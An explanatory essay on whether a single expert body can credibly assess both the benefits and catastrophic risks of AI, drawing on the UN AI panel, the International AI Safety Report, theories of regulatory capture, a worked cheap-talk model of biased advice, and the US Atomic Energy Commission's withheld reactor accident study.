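# Can one expert body credibly assess both the benefits and the catastrophic risks of AI?

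## What is being asked, and who assesses AI now?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine systems that learn from data to produce text, images, predictions, decisions or actions. Governments can now consult two international expert groups for scientists' views on AI. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The other is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covers opportunities, risks and impacts in a single report. The United Nations (UN) General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026.

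Both are assessment bodies, meaning groups of experts who review existing evidence for governments but make no rules. The first full edition of the risk report, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), recommends no specific policies and leaves any full account of AI's benefits to others. The UN panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy", according to UN News' *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the risk report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

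The bodies that assess AI differ in whether they cover both its benefits and its catastrophic risks, which may matter a great deal. When the same people judge both, does one judgement distort the other? And will governments believe their conclusions more or less readily than those of a report on risks alone?

### Describing, promoting and regulating

People often confuse three different jobs when they argue about expert bodies. In the first, called combined assessment, an organisation describes both the benefits and the risks of a technology but has no duty to promote it. In the second, an organisation has a duty to promote a technology and also judges how dangerous it is. In the third, an organisation promotes a technology and also writes and enforces the safety rules, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did for nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. The second and third jobs are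 dual mandates, meaning that one organisation has a legal duty both to promote a technology and to control or judge its dangers.

Evidence against having one agency both promote and regulate a technology does not necessarily apply to a panel that assesses both benefits and risks. An agency responsible for getting reactors built has an incentive to call them safe, while a panel of scientists that reports AI's uses in both medical screening and fraud has no such incentive. Its members may be biased by an employer, a funder or a career in the field, but so could the members of a panel that covered only risks, since it would recruit from the same field.

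Three older bodies are often cited as models for an AI body, though they do not all do the same job: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments.

| Body | Describes benefits as well as risks? | Duty to promote a technology? | Makes rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
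| IPCC | Covers climate harms and the options for responding to them | No | No |
| IAEA | Yes | Yes, peaceful uses of nuclear energy | Sets safety standards; national regulators license reactors |
| WHO | Yes, for vaccines and treatments | Promotes health, not a technology | Mostly recommends, but also administers binding health regulations |
| International AI Safety Report | Mentions benefits, assesses risks | No | No |
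| UN panel on AI | Yes | No | No |

The IAEA comes closest to a dual mandate. Its Statute gives it the aim of enlarging atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, and also the power to set safety standards. It promotes the technology and judges its safety, but it is not a regulator in the full sense. The WHO's duty is to health, which would count against a vaccine that did more harm than good, but its reputation would also be at stake after decades of campaigning for vaccination. The IPCC has no technology to promote, and of the older bodies, its work is the most like a combined assessment of benefits and risks. However, it mostly weighs the harms of climate change against the costs and benefits of responding, whereas AI's benefits and harms come from the same systems.

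Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a former research lead for the UN's advisory body on AI, groups these bodies by who collects the data and who analyses them in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. This puts the WHO and the IAEA together, because both draw on reports from national authorities. Grouping them by whether they have a duty to promote a technology would separate them.

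Neither AI body has a duty to promote AI, though both have links to efforts to promote it. The UN General Assembly created the UN panel in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), "to promote scientific understanding" rather than AI itself. The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the same resolution set up, partly to help AI serve the UN's development goals. The UK government supports the risk report, and in the foreword to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a British minister hopes that a shared understanding of AI will "enable adoption". Each report's writers had full discretion over its content.

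### Catastrophic risk and two kinds of credibility

A catastrophic risk is a possible harm so large or irreversible that it would be unacceptable to let it happen and learn from it afterward. Aviation regulators learn from crashes, but no regulator could take that approach to an engineered pandemic or to AI systems that had escaped human control. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns that novices might use AI maliciously in biotechnology and other fields, and that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems.

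Both AI bodies describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act well but may have missed the chance to act by the time it arrives. The lack of evidence also makes the assessors hard to judge. Weather forecasters earn trust because anyone can check their forecasts against the weather, but nobody can score a panel's record on catastrophes that have not happened. Readers have to judge such a panel by its reasoning and how it works, including the pressures on its members. The panel's design therefore matters more for catastrophic risks than for everyday harms that leave a trail of data.

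"Credible" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. An assessment can be credible because it is accurate, meaning that its conclusions match the evidence and it is honest about what remains uncertain. It can also be credible because it is believed, meaning that governments that disagree about AI all accept it as a starting point. A report can be credible in one sense but not the other. For example, a panel could win every government's acceptance by leaving out anything that one of them would object to.

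The dispute over the UN panel's membership suggests that people's belief in an expert body may depend little on its findings. The United States objected to how the UN chose the members, and its representative said, the Inquirer reported, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian regimes. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, in effect replied by describing the procedure, in which three UN offices and agencies independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Two American scientists still sit on the panel in a personal capacity. The risk report's narrower remit has not secured lasting US participation either. The US government nominated an expert to advise on the 2025 edition but is not listed among the nominating governments in the 2026 edition. One country's behaviour is weak evidence, and its reasons may have nothing to do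 with either report's scope.

Cash, Clark, Alcock and colleagues (2002) studied how research reaches decision-makers in settings that included American water management, El Niño forecasting in the Pacific and southern Africa, and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that useful information must be salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. *From regional climate models to usable information* defines these terms. Information is salient if it bears on the choices its users face. It is credible if it meets "standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy". It is legitimate if the people who produced it were fair and unbiased and took account of the values and interests of those concerned.

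Credibility in this sense is close to accuracy, though a claim can meet every scientific standard and still turn out wrong. Whether governments that disagree believe an assessment depends on all three qualities, and the American complaint was about legitimacy. Cash and his co-authors also stress that strengthening one quality can weaken another, especially when a body serves several audiences. The UN panel's rules are an example. The General Assembly allowed no more than two members of any one nationality, and required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. That makes the panel more legitimate to most governments. But the panel reports that companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, so the cap probably keeps out some of the people who know those models best. On this account, a body should aim for enough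 of each quality, because maximising one could leave it short on another.

### From Bletchley Park to the UN panel

Governments launched the two exercises separately. In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. An interim version, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, came out in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul. The first full report, by 96 experts, followed in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris.

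The UN process also began in 2023, when Guterres created an advisory body on AI. It recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and in September 2024 member states included both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations over the terms of reference, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325. Spain's foreign ministry took this as a sign of broad international support in *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). The resolution excludes military AI from the panel's remit, so some of the gravest uses of the technology fall outside its work for reasons unrelated to benefits.

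The second risk report appeared on 3 February 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Singer and Munga's (2026) notice for the Carnegie Endowment. The report's writers had narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and had dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN panel. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members the same month. This amounts to a two-track model, with a broad UN assessment beside a separate, independent report on the risks of advanced AI.

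The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it in Geneva the following week. The United Nations (2026) promises a first comprehensive report in 2027, and the next Dialogue is scheduled for May of that year in New York, according to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. Political demand for such work has since grown. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

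### One body or two?

One argument for a single body is that government decisions depend on both benefits and risks. A health minister deciding whether hospitals may use an AI tool needs to know what it does for patients as well as what can go wrong, and a report on risks covers only the latter.

There is also a political case for assessing benefits and risks together. Fournier-Tombs argues that a joint account lets states with different views of AI approach cooperation from a basis of mutual understanding. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives all countries the same evidence to work from, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The UN panel finds that adoption in the global South lags far behind the North, and for governments in that position, access to the technology may be the pressing question. Fournier-Tombs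 adds that where there is little adoption there is little risk. That is true of a faulty hospital tool, but a pandemic started with the help of AI would reach countries whether or not they used the technology. Somebody therefore has to persuade governments with little AI of their own that they are also in danger, and a panel that has taken their interest in access seriously may be better placed to do so.

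The case against a single body is that it will soften its warnings, even if everyone acts in good faith. When 40 people from different backgrounds have to accept a text, a sentence that five of them dislike may be cut. The UN panel asks its members for broad agreement rather than unanimity, which reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. The panel also promises balance, which it defines as assessing data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". That is a sound rule for weighing evidence, but during drafting it can lead members to give good and bad news equal space even where the evidence leans one way. A warning about loss of control also has to compete for ministers' attention with findings on agriculture, schools and jobs.

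A report on risks alone may attract contributors who already worry about AI, and governments keen on the technology can dismiss it as one-sided. Bengio and his colleagues explained that they had narrowed their second report because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. They did not mention any fear that a broader report would soften its warnings. Their argument supports relying on specialists but leaves the question of bias open.

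The two positions can both be right, since the first is largely about whether people believe an assessment and whether it is complete, and the second is about whether it is accurate. Simply comparing the two AI reports can't settle the matter, because they share people and sources. Besides Bengio, at least two members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, served as senior advisers to the 2026 risk report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma. If the reports agree, it may be because the same people read the same studies. Nuclear power, offshore drilling and public health are better tests because people can compare what the experts said with what happened next.

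## How could promotion or private interest distort expert judgement?

Expert judgement can be distorted without bribery. Economists and legal scholars have described several ways in which officials come to favour an industry they ought to judge impartially. They mostly had regulators in mind, who can force companies to do things. An assessment body can't, so some of these explanations fit it poorly, though others fit it equally well.

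### Organised industries and scattered voters

Capture is the process by which a public body comes to serve the industry or interest it should be judging. The best-known account is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that industries usually seek out regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit, whereas many economists at the time thought that governments regulated industries to protect the public.

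The argument starts from the premise that only a government can legally take people's money or stop them from trading, and that companies can profit from this power. They may want subsidies, but they often gain more from rules that keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

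Voters put up with this because each of them loses too little to fight it. Stigler put the cost of quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year or more, about $25 for each American. Few people would study oil policy to save $25, and in elections they vote for candidates rather than oil policies. The oil companies that gained from the quotas had far more at stake, and they could repay helpful politicians with votes and campaign money. A politician who refused favours to ten large industries would face ten well-funded opponents and win few votes for doing so.

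Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways with long hauls had less reason to lobby against them. As the theory predicted, states set looser limits where railway hauls were long and where farmers owned many trucks. Together with the quality of the roads, these factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits between states for four-wheeled trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheeled ones. A second test, on when states began licensing barbers, lawyers and other occupations, gave weaker results, and more than half of the estimated effects were not statistically significant.

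Later economists kept the mechanism but claimed less for it. A fifty-year retrospective in ProMarket lists "overclaims" as the first weakness of Stigler's article. Sam Peltzman holds that a rule can protect the public and favour established companies at the same time, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, American law requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small ones.

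An assessment body grants no licences or subsidies, so companies would gain much less by capturing it than by capturing a regulator. A company that won over every member of the UN panel would not get a law, but it would influence a text that governments read before they write their laws, which is useful to a company that expects regulation. Companies would also still have a stronger motive than the public to influence the body. A strict rule on AI would immediately affect a handful of developers, and they would know it. The people it might save from a catastrophe live in every country, and most of them will never read an expert report or write to its authors.

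Stigler thought it was pointless to lecture regulators about their duty. To change their behaviour, reformers would have to change who supports them politically and reward them for something other than serving the industry. For an assessment body, that means looking at who appoints the members, who pays the staff, and who can decline to renew the appointments or the funding.

### Depending on the industry for facts

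Companies can also shape a decision by supplying most of the information behind it. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The law requires the agency to consider everything that anyone submits about a proposed rule, however long, and companies can send studies, letters and petitions at every stage. The agency also expects companies to challenge its rules in court, where a technical mistake could invalidate the rule, so its staff consult the industry before they publish a proposal. The rule then grows longer and more technical. Environmental groups with small budgets find it expensive to follow, and they struggle to interest donors or journalists in its details, so many drop out.

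None of this requires weak or dishonest officials. Wagner stresses that information capture can happen even when staff are determined to resist it, or when companies aren't trying to manipulate anyone. One EPA official said that without the industry's help the agency would write ridiculous rules "because we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating".

Wagner and several colleagues counted the contacts the EPA recorded while drafting its rules on hazardous air pollutants. Before publishing a proposal, the agency had an average of 153 meetings, calls and letters with industry per rule, compared with 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. After publication, industry sent more than 76% of the comments. Cary Coglianese had found a similar pattern in the agency's hazardous waste rules from 1988 to 1991. Businesses took part in 96% of those rules and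 national environmental groups in 44%.

These figures show who talked to the agency, but not that its rules were worse as a result. Companies may have had more to say because they knew more. Wagner argues that groups that submit more technical comments tend to have more influence, partly because each detailed comment could lead to a lawsuit, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on who contacted the agency.

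An assessment body is under less pressure of this kind, because it issues no rules that a company could challenge in court. However, it may depend on companies for facts even more than the EPA does. Developers know how they trained their newest models, what their internal tests found and which results they decided not to publish. Experts who review the published evidence can't take those unpublished results into account. Companies have more reason to publicise a system that helps doctors than a test that went badly, though some do publish such tests. A panel could therefore weigh its evidence fairly and still be too optimistic.

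The problem affects risk-only reports as well as combined assessments, since both need the same information. It may be worse for combined assessments, which have to compare well-documented benefits with poorly documented dangers.

### Sharing the industry's outlook

Officials can also come to share the industry's views. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why American bank regulators made so many mistakes before 2008 and why those mistakes so often suited the banks. Many regulators seem to have sincerely believed that freer financial markets were good for the public, though hopes of jobs in banking might also have played a part. Kwak described three influences that could have made that belief easier to adopt.

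People trust those they see as members of their own group. When the Swiss army randomly assigned trainee officers to platoons, the officers trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. When an executive at a large bank mistook a visiting regulator for a member of the new consumer protection team, the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you." Bank regulators often had careers that overlapped with those of bankers, and between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

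People also defer to those of higher status, even when the status has nothing to do with the question. In one experiment, researchers labelled some players "stars" after a trivia quiz, in effect at random, and other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Banking had wealth and glamour, and Nobel laureates supported its theories. Under the older rules, regulators treated every mortgage as exactly half as risky as a commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was statistical models that famous economists endorsed but many regulators could not check.

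Finally, people find it hard to disappoint someone they will meet again. After financial reform moved from the US Congress to the agencies, the chair of one agency estimated that more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. Consumer groups could win attention during a public debate but couldn't keep visiting regulators month after month.

The experiments show that these influences are real, but the players were mostly students with little money at stake. Researchers cannot randomly assign friends to regulators and compare the resulting banking rules. Kwak accepted in the chapter that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, and conceded this to critics again in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). Under a strict definition of capture, the industry must also have caused the bias on purpose,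 so regulators who simply came to agree with their friends would not count as captured.

Of the three kinds of capture, this one applies most easily to advisers, because it works by influencing beliefs, and an assessment body has only its beliefs to offer. Many academics who study advanced AI have taught, worked with or trained beside the people who now build it, and the companies have plenty of money and prestige.

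A shared outlook can also make experts too worried. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with EPA staff, who tend to join because they care about the environment and whom some critics accuse of favouring environmental groups. A risks-only report may attract contributors who are already worried, and they too would want to keep their colleagues' respect. Appointing people with no financial ties to industry would not remove that pressure.

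### Why promotion crowds out prevention

Even without outside influence, an organisation with two jobs will tend to neglect the one whose results are harder to see. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, analysed this problem between an employer and a worker, using schools as an example. Teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test scores may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which the tests don't measure.

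In the model, a worker divides effort between tasks. The employer can't see the effort, only a result for each task, which luck and measurement error also affect. Pay consists of a fixed salary plus a bonus for each result. The worker values the job at

expected pay − cost of effort − ½ × *r* × variance of pay,

where *r* stands for how strongly the worker dislikes risk. When a result is very noisy, a bonus based on it makes pay a lottery, and the employer would have to offer a great deal more money to make up for that. The employer therefore pays little or no bonus for the task that is hard to measure.

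When a worker divides limited attention between two tasks and only one can be measured, a bonus for that task draws effort away from the other. If the employer needs both done, the best contract may have no bonus, provided the worker will do a reasonable job for a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest this helps explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure part of the work.

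Success at preventing a rare catastrophe is very hard to measure. Suppose that careful work cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. This is an enormous achievement, but over ten years it raises the chance that nothing happens only from 99.0% to 99.9%. A minister looking back would almost certainly see no disaster either way, so could not tell excellent safety staff from useless ones. Promotion, by contrast, produces visible results every year, such as new power stations, higher exports or more hospitals using a technology.

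An agency with a dual mandate therefore has a reason to let safety slip even if every employee cares about it. Staff who work on promotion can point to their results when they ask for money or a better job, but staff who work on prevention mostly can't. Members of an assessment body have no performance targets, but they have limited time and want their work to be noticed. A chapter on AI in farming can cite yields and prices, and readers can soon check whether it was right. A chapter on loss of control is harder to write well, and its authors may never learn whether they succeeded.

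In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, even if the workers are equally able. The employer can then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without drawing anyone away from the work that is hard to measure. This supports separating promotion from safety, but it is a much weaker reason to separate the study of benefits from the study of risks, because a panel can get the same protection by not rewarding its members for popular findings. The model also assumes that tasks compete for the worker's attention, whereas someone who has learned how an AI system works can use that knowledge to judge both what it is good for and how it might fail.

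### A worked example of biased advice

Bias that governments know about also affects what they can learn from an adviser. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an expert who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and whose preferred decision differs slightly from the decision-maker's. Economists call this "cheap talk", because the expert can send any message without penalty and the decision-maker can't check it.

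Suppose a government has to decide how widely to deploy a new AI system, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (without limit). It wants to match the highest safe level as closely as possible, but knows only that this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its adviser knows the safe level exactly but always wants deployment set 0.1 above that level, perhaps because of a job in the industry or sincere enthusiasm for the technology.

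The adviser can't simply report the number. If the safe level were 0.4 and the government believed whatever it heard, the adviser would report 0.5 to get the preferred outcome. A government that understood this would subtract 0.1 from every report. The adviser would then report 0.6, the government would subtract 0.2, and the reports would soon be uninformative.

Vaguer messages can survive, because exaggerating a vague message means exaggerating by a lot. Imagine that the adviser can say only "low" or "high", and that "low" means a safe level somewhere below a break point *x*. A government that hears "low" does best to act in the middle of the lower range, at *x*/2. If it hears "high", it acts in the middle of the upper range, at (1 + *x*)/2. The government can believe these messages only if an adviser who finds the safe level to be exactly *x* has no preference between them. That adviser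 wants *x* + 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

*x* + 0.1 = ½ × [*x*/2 + (1 + *x*)/2] = *x*/2 + 0.25

This gives *x* = 0.3. The government acts at 0.15 when it hears "low" and at 0.65 when it hears "high". An adviser who finds a safe level below 0.3 prefers 0.15 to 0.65, even with the bias, so "low" is an honest message. Above 0.3 the adviser prefers 0.65, so "high" is honest too.

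A third message won't work, because the same condition makes each range wider than the one below it by 0.4, which is four times the bias. Two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale. Three would need widths of *w*, *w* + 0.4 and *w* + 0.8, which add up to more than 1, the length of the scale, even if *w* is zero.

The value of the advice is how much it reduces the government's expected squared error, which is the squared gap between its action and the safe level, averaged over all possible safe levels. With no advice, the government acts at 0.5 and its expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With the two messages, the error is (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031. The biased adviser removes more than 60% of the error, while an honest one would have removed all of it. The same method works for other sizes of bias, assuming that the two sides settle on the most informative messages available.

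| How much more deployment the adviser wants | Messages the government can believe | Government's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any exact figure | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | None | 0.083 |

When the adviser's bias reaches 0.25, the lower of the two ranges shrinks to nothing, so the government learns nothing from the adviser and acts as if it had none. Dean (2017) derives the general condition step by step in the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, with the bias in the opposite direction.

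The adviser loses from this too. With two messages, the expected squared gap between what the government does and what the adviser wants is 0.041. If the adviser could be bound to tell the truth, it would be only 0.01, because the government would always act just 0.1 lower than the adviser wants. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Cheap Talk* that both sides in this version of the model prefer the more informative outcome. Experts who want governments to listen therefore have their own reasons to accept rules on disclosing interests or standing aside from a decision.

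"Low" is the more useful message because it places the safe level within a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. An enthusiast's warning is informative because enthusiasts don't like giving warnings. If the adviser instead wants 0.1 less deployment than the government does, the break falls at 0.7, and the adviser's reassurances are more precise than their warnings. If governments think the writers of a risks-only report are cautious by temperament, they will learn less from its warnings than from the same warnings by writers who had also taken the benefits seriously. This is one of the better arguments for combined assessment, though it holds only if governments don't suspect the combined panel of a bias towards the technology.

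A government's suspicion of bias matters as much as actual bias. If it wrongly believed that an honest adviser had a bias of 0.25, it would ignore everything the adviser reported.

### How far the model applies

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected false statements in the original proof, but the theorem still holds. It also has some experimental support. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) describes laboratory tests in which, as the theory predicts, players passed on less information as their interests diverged. Their average earnings were also almost exactly as predicted. But the players who knew the truth consistently revealed more of it than they would have if they had cared only about their own payoffs.

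One likely reason is that many people dislike lying. Scientists may dislike it more than most. They also have reputations to protect, unlike the adviser in the model, who speaks once and never meets the government again.

The model also assumes that readers can't check what the expert says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from a second family of theories, in which experts can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. A scientific review belongs mostly in the second family, because readers can look up its sources. A biased review is therefore more likely to leave out an awkward study, or give it one line, than to misreport it. Claims about catastrophes that have never happened rest more on judgement, which readers can't look up, so that part of a review is closer to cheap talk.

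Advice usually covers more than one question, which makes it easier to learn from a biased adviser. Wolitzky describes a seller with two products who wants the customer to buy either of them. The customer has no reason to believe the seller's claim that both are excellent, but can believe the seller about which is better, since the seller earns the same from each. Similarly, a government could doubt an industry scientist's view that AI is safe overall and still trust the scientist's ranking of which uses are most dangerous.

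Two of the model's assumptions matter particularly for catastrophic risk. The first is that the adviser knows the safe level exactly, whereas real experts on advanced AI disagree widely about it. The second is squared error, which makes deploying too much no worse than deploying too little by the same amount. In the example, the government goes beyond the safe level half the time, by as much as 0.35. That may be tolerable if the result is some faulty software, but not if it is a pandemic. A government that feared overshooting would act well below the middle of each range, which would widen its disagreement with an adviser who wanted more deployment.

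### One neutral investigator or two advocates?

The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 that two advocates, each working for one side, can uncover more information than a single neutral investigator, who might seem the natural remedy for bias.

In an invented example, a government approves a technology if it receives evidence of benefit, restricts it if it receives evidence of harm, and changes nothing if it receives both or neither. Each kind of evidence exists half the time, and an investigator has to look for it. The government can't see how hard the investigator has looked, so it rewards the investigator only when a report changes its decision.

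An investigator who looks only for benefits earns the reward half the time. One who looks for both benefits and harms, and reports everything, earns it only when exactly one kind of evidence turns up, which is also half the time. The second search therefore doubles the work without raising the expected reward. If the investigator can hide evidence, searching for both does raise the expected reward, but only because the investigator can hide one kind when both turn up.

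Now suppose the government hires two advocates. One earns a reward if the government approves the technology, and the other if the government restricts it. An advocate who searches for evidence has a one in four chance of winning the reward, and one who doesn't search has no chance, so a large enough reward keeps both searching. Neither can hide what the other finds, so the government gets all the evidence without hiring anyone impartial.

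Many courts work this way, and it suggests that a government might learn more from a committed report on risks and a committed report on benefits than from one balanced panel. It also fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put different tasks in different jobs. But the argument assumes a judge who can understand both sides, and ministers with little technical staff may be left with two reports they can't reconcile.

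Balanced judgement also needs advocates with similar resources on each side. The EPA's rules on air pollutants had advocates on both sides in principle, but industry made more than 200 recorded contacts for every one made by a public interest group. AI companies already have the money and data to make the case for benefits, so a publicly funded report on risks could reduce the imbalance.

Catastrophic risk weakens the argument further, because the two advocates would have different kinds of evidence. The advocate for the technology can point to patients treated and hours saved. If the disaster has never happened, the advocate for caution has to rely on laboratory tests, near misses and reasoning. A judge who counts only direct evidence would rule for the technology every time until the disaster occurred.

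## What happened when agencies both promoted and regulated a technology?

The best evidence on how promotion affects judgement comes from the files of the US Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress told it both "to encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy and to write rules protecting the public from radiation, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work. The Atomic Energy Commission also developed nuclear weapons. Its staff had to judge how bad a reactor disaster could be when none had yet happened, and a frightening answer would have hurt the industry their colleagues were building.

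### The accident study that the commission kept back

Companies that planned to run reactors wanted protection against claims too large for them to pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gave them $500 million of government cover beyond the $60 million that private insurers would offer. While Congress was considering the law, its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked how much harm a reactor accident could do. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which universities ran for the Atomic Energy Commission, estimated a worst case of 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of damage. The commission polled experts on the odds and settled on about one in a million a year for each reactor, as Wellock (2021) recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the Brookhaven figures for years.

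In 1964, with the insurance law due to expire in 1967, the Joint Committee asked for an update. In *Containing the Atom*, Walker (1992) used the commission's records to reconstruct what followed. Clifford Beck, the most senior technical official on the regulatory staff, led a steering committee. At its first meeting, the members agreed to be as objective as possible and to avoid both "over-pessimism", which might turn the public against nuclear energy, and "under-pessimism", which might look like a whitewash. Some members expected a milder result than in 1957 because engineers had since improved reactors' safety equipment.

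The result was much worse. The new reactors were several times larger and held more radioactive material. Kenneth Downes, who led the Brookhaven team, had to describe the worst accident that nobody could rule out, so his team assumed that the safety equipment failed. They declined to estimate how likely the accident was because they had too little data. One of their estimates was 45,000 deaths, and they put the damage at up to $17 billion. Downes said radioactivity could spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

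An official in the division that developed civilian reactors suggested studying "reasonable accidents" instead of the worst case. He feared that opponents, including the coal industry, would quote the worst-case figures and ignore any statement about how unlikely such an accident was. A safety researcher at Oak Ridge National Laboratory told Downes that the study would harm nuclear science. David Okrent, who represented the commission's independent safety advisers, complained that his colleagues secretly hoped someone else would "supply optimistic probabilities".

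The commission did hire a firm, the Planning Research Corporation, to estimate the odds. It looked at 1,500 reactor-years of operation, meaning the number of reactors multiplied by the years each had run, and was 95% sure that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was no more than 1 in 500 for each reactor. That sounds alarming, but it mostly reflects how short the record was. If the true chance were 1 in 500 a year, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe would be

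(1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A record of that length without a catastrophe therefore rules out a chance above 1 in 500 with 95% confidence, but gives little indication of how far below that the true figure lies. To show in the same way that the chance was under one in a million, the industry would have needed about three million reactor-years without a catastrophe, or 1,000 reactors running for 3,000 years. The firm's other method relied more on expert judgement and gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The regulatory staff thought these figures were useless.

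The commission's two jobs also required it to make conflicting arguments. It had to persuade Congress that a serious accident was possible to get the insurance renewed, but convince people that such an accident would not happen to license reactors near cities. John Palfrey, one of the five commissioners, told his colleagues that they were calling the risk "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies to bear, and that holding back the Brookhaven work would make them look worse.

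Beck proposed publishing a short summary without the damage figures and a detailed study some months later. He showed the drafts to the reactor safety committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, whose members wanted the public to see no more than a few bland phrases. In June 1965 the commission sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter, which the commission's chairman had first cleared with Chet Holifield, the congressman whose question had prompted the update. The letter described major accidents as even less likely than before and the possible damage as "substantially more", without giving a number. One commissioner persuaded a trade journal's editors to print nothing about the study. Palfrey gave in too, and told a campaigner who asked for a copy that no new report existed. The commission did not release the drafts until 1973, when a lawyer for antinuclear groups threatened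 to sue.

Walker concluded that "the agency's commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulatory program". He was a historian for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sponsored the book but gave him full access and independence. His evidence is unusually direct because the officials wrote down their reasons. They were more worried about how opponents would use the calculations than about whether the calculations were right.

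The promotional motive affected what the commission published more than what its scientists concluded. The Brookhaven scientists kept to their assumptions under pressure, and Walker thought that the letter to Congress summarised their conclusions accurately, if delicately. He also thought that the update contained no major technical advance, so reactor engineers lost little when the commission shelved it. But shelving it kept its numbers from the public. When readers can check an expert's sources, we should expect bias to take this form, as omission.

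### A study meant to reassure

Until the mid-1960s, the commission could argue that the building around a reactor would contain any accident. In 1966 its advisers realised that the molten core of a large reactor might burn through the vessel and breach the building. From then on, defenders of nuclear power had to argue that a meltdown was extremely unlikely, and they needed figures to prove it.

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, but its staff could still reject the industry's safety claims. General Electric, which made reactors, put the odds of an accident in which a reactor fails to shut down when it should below one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, called this "nonsense", and the commission's staff estimated the chance that a shutdown system would fail at about one in 1,000.

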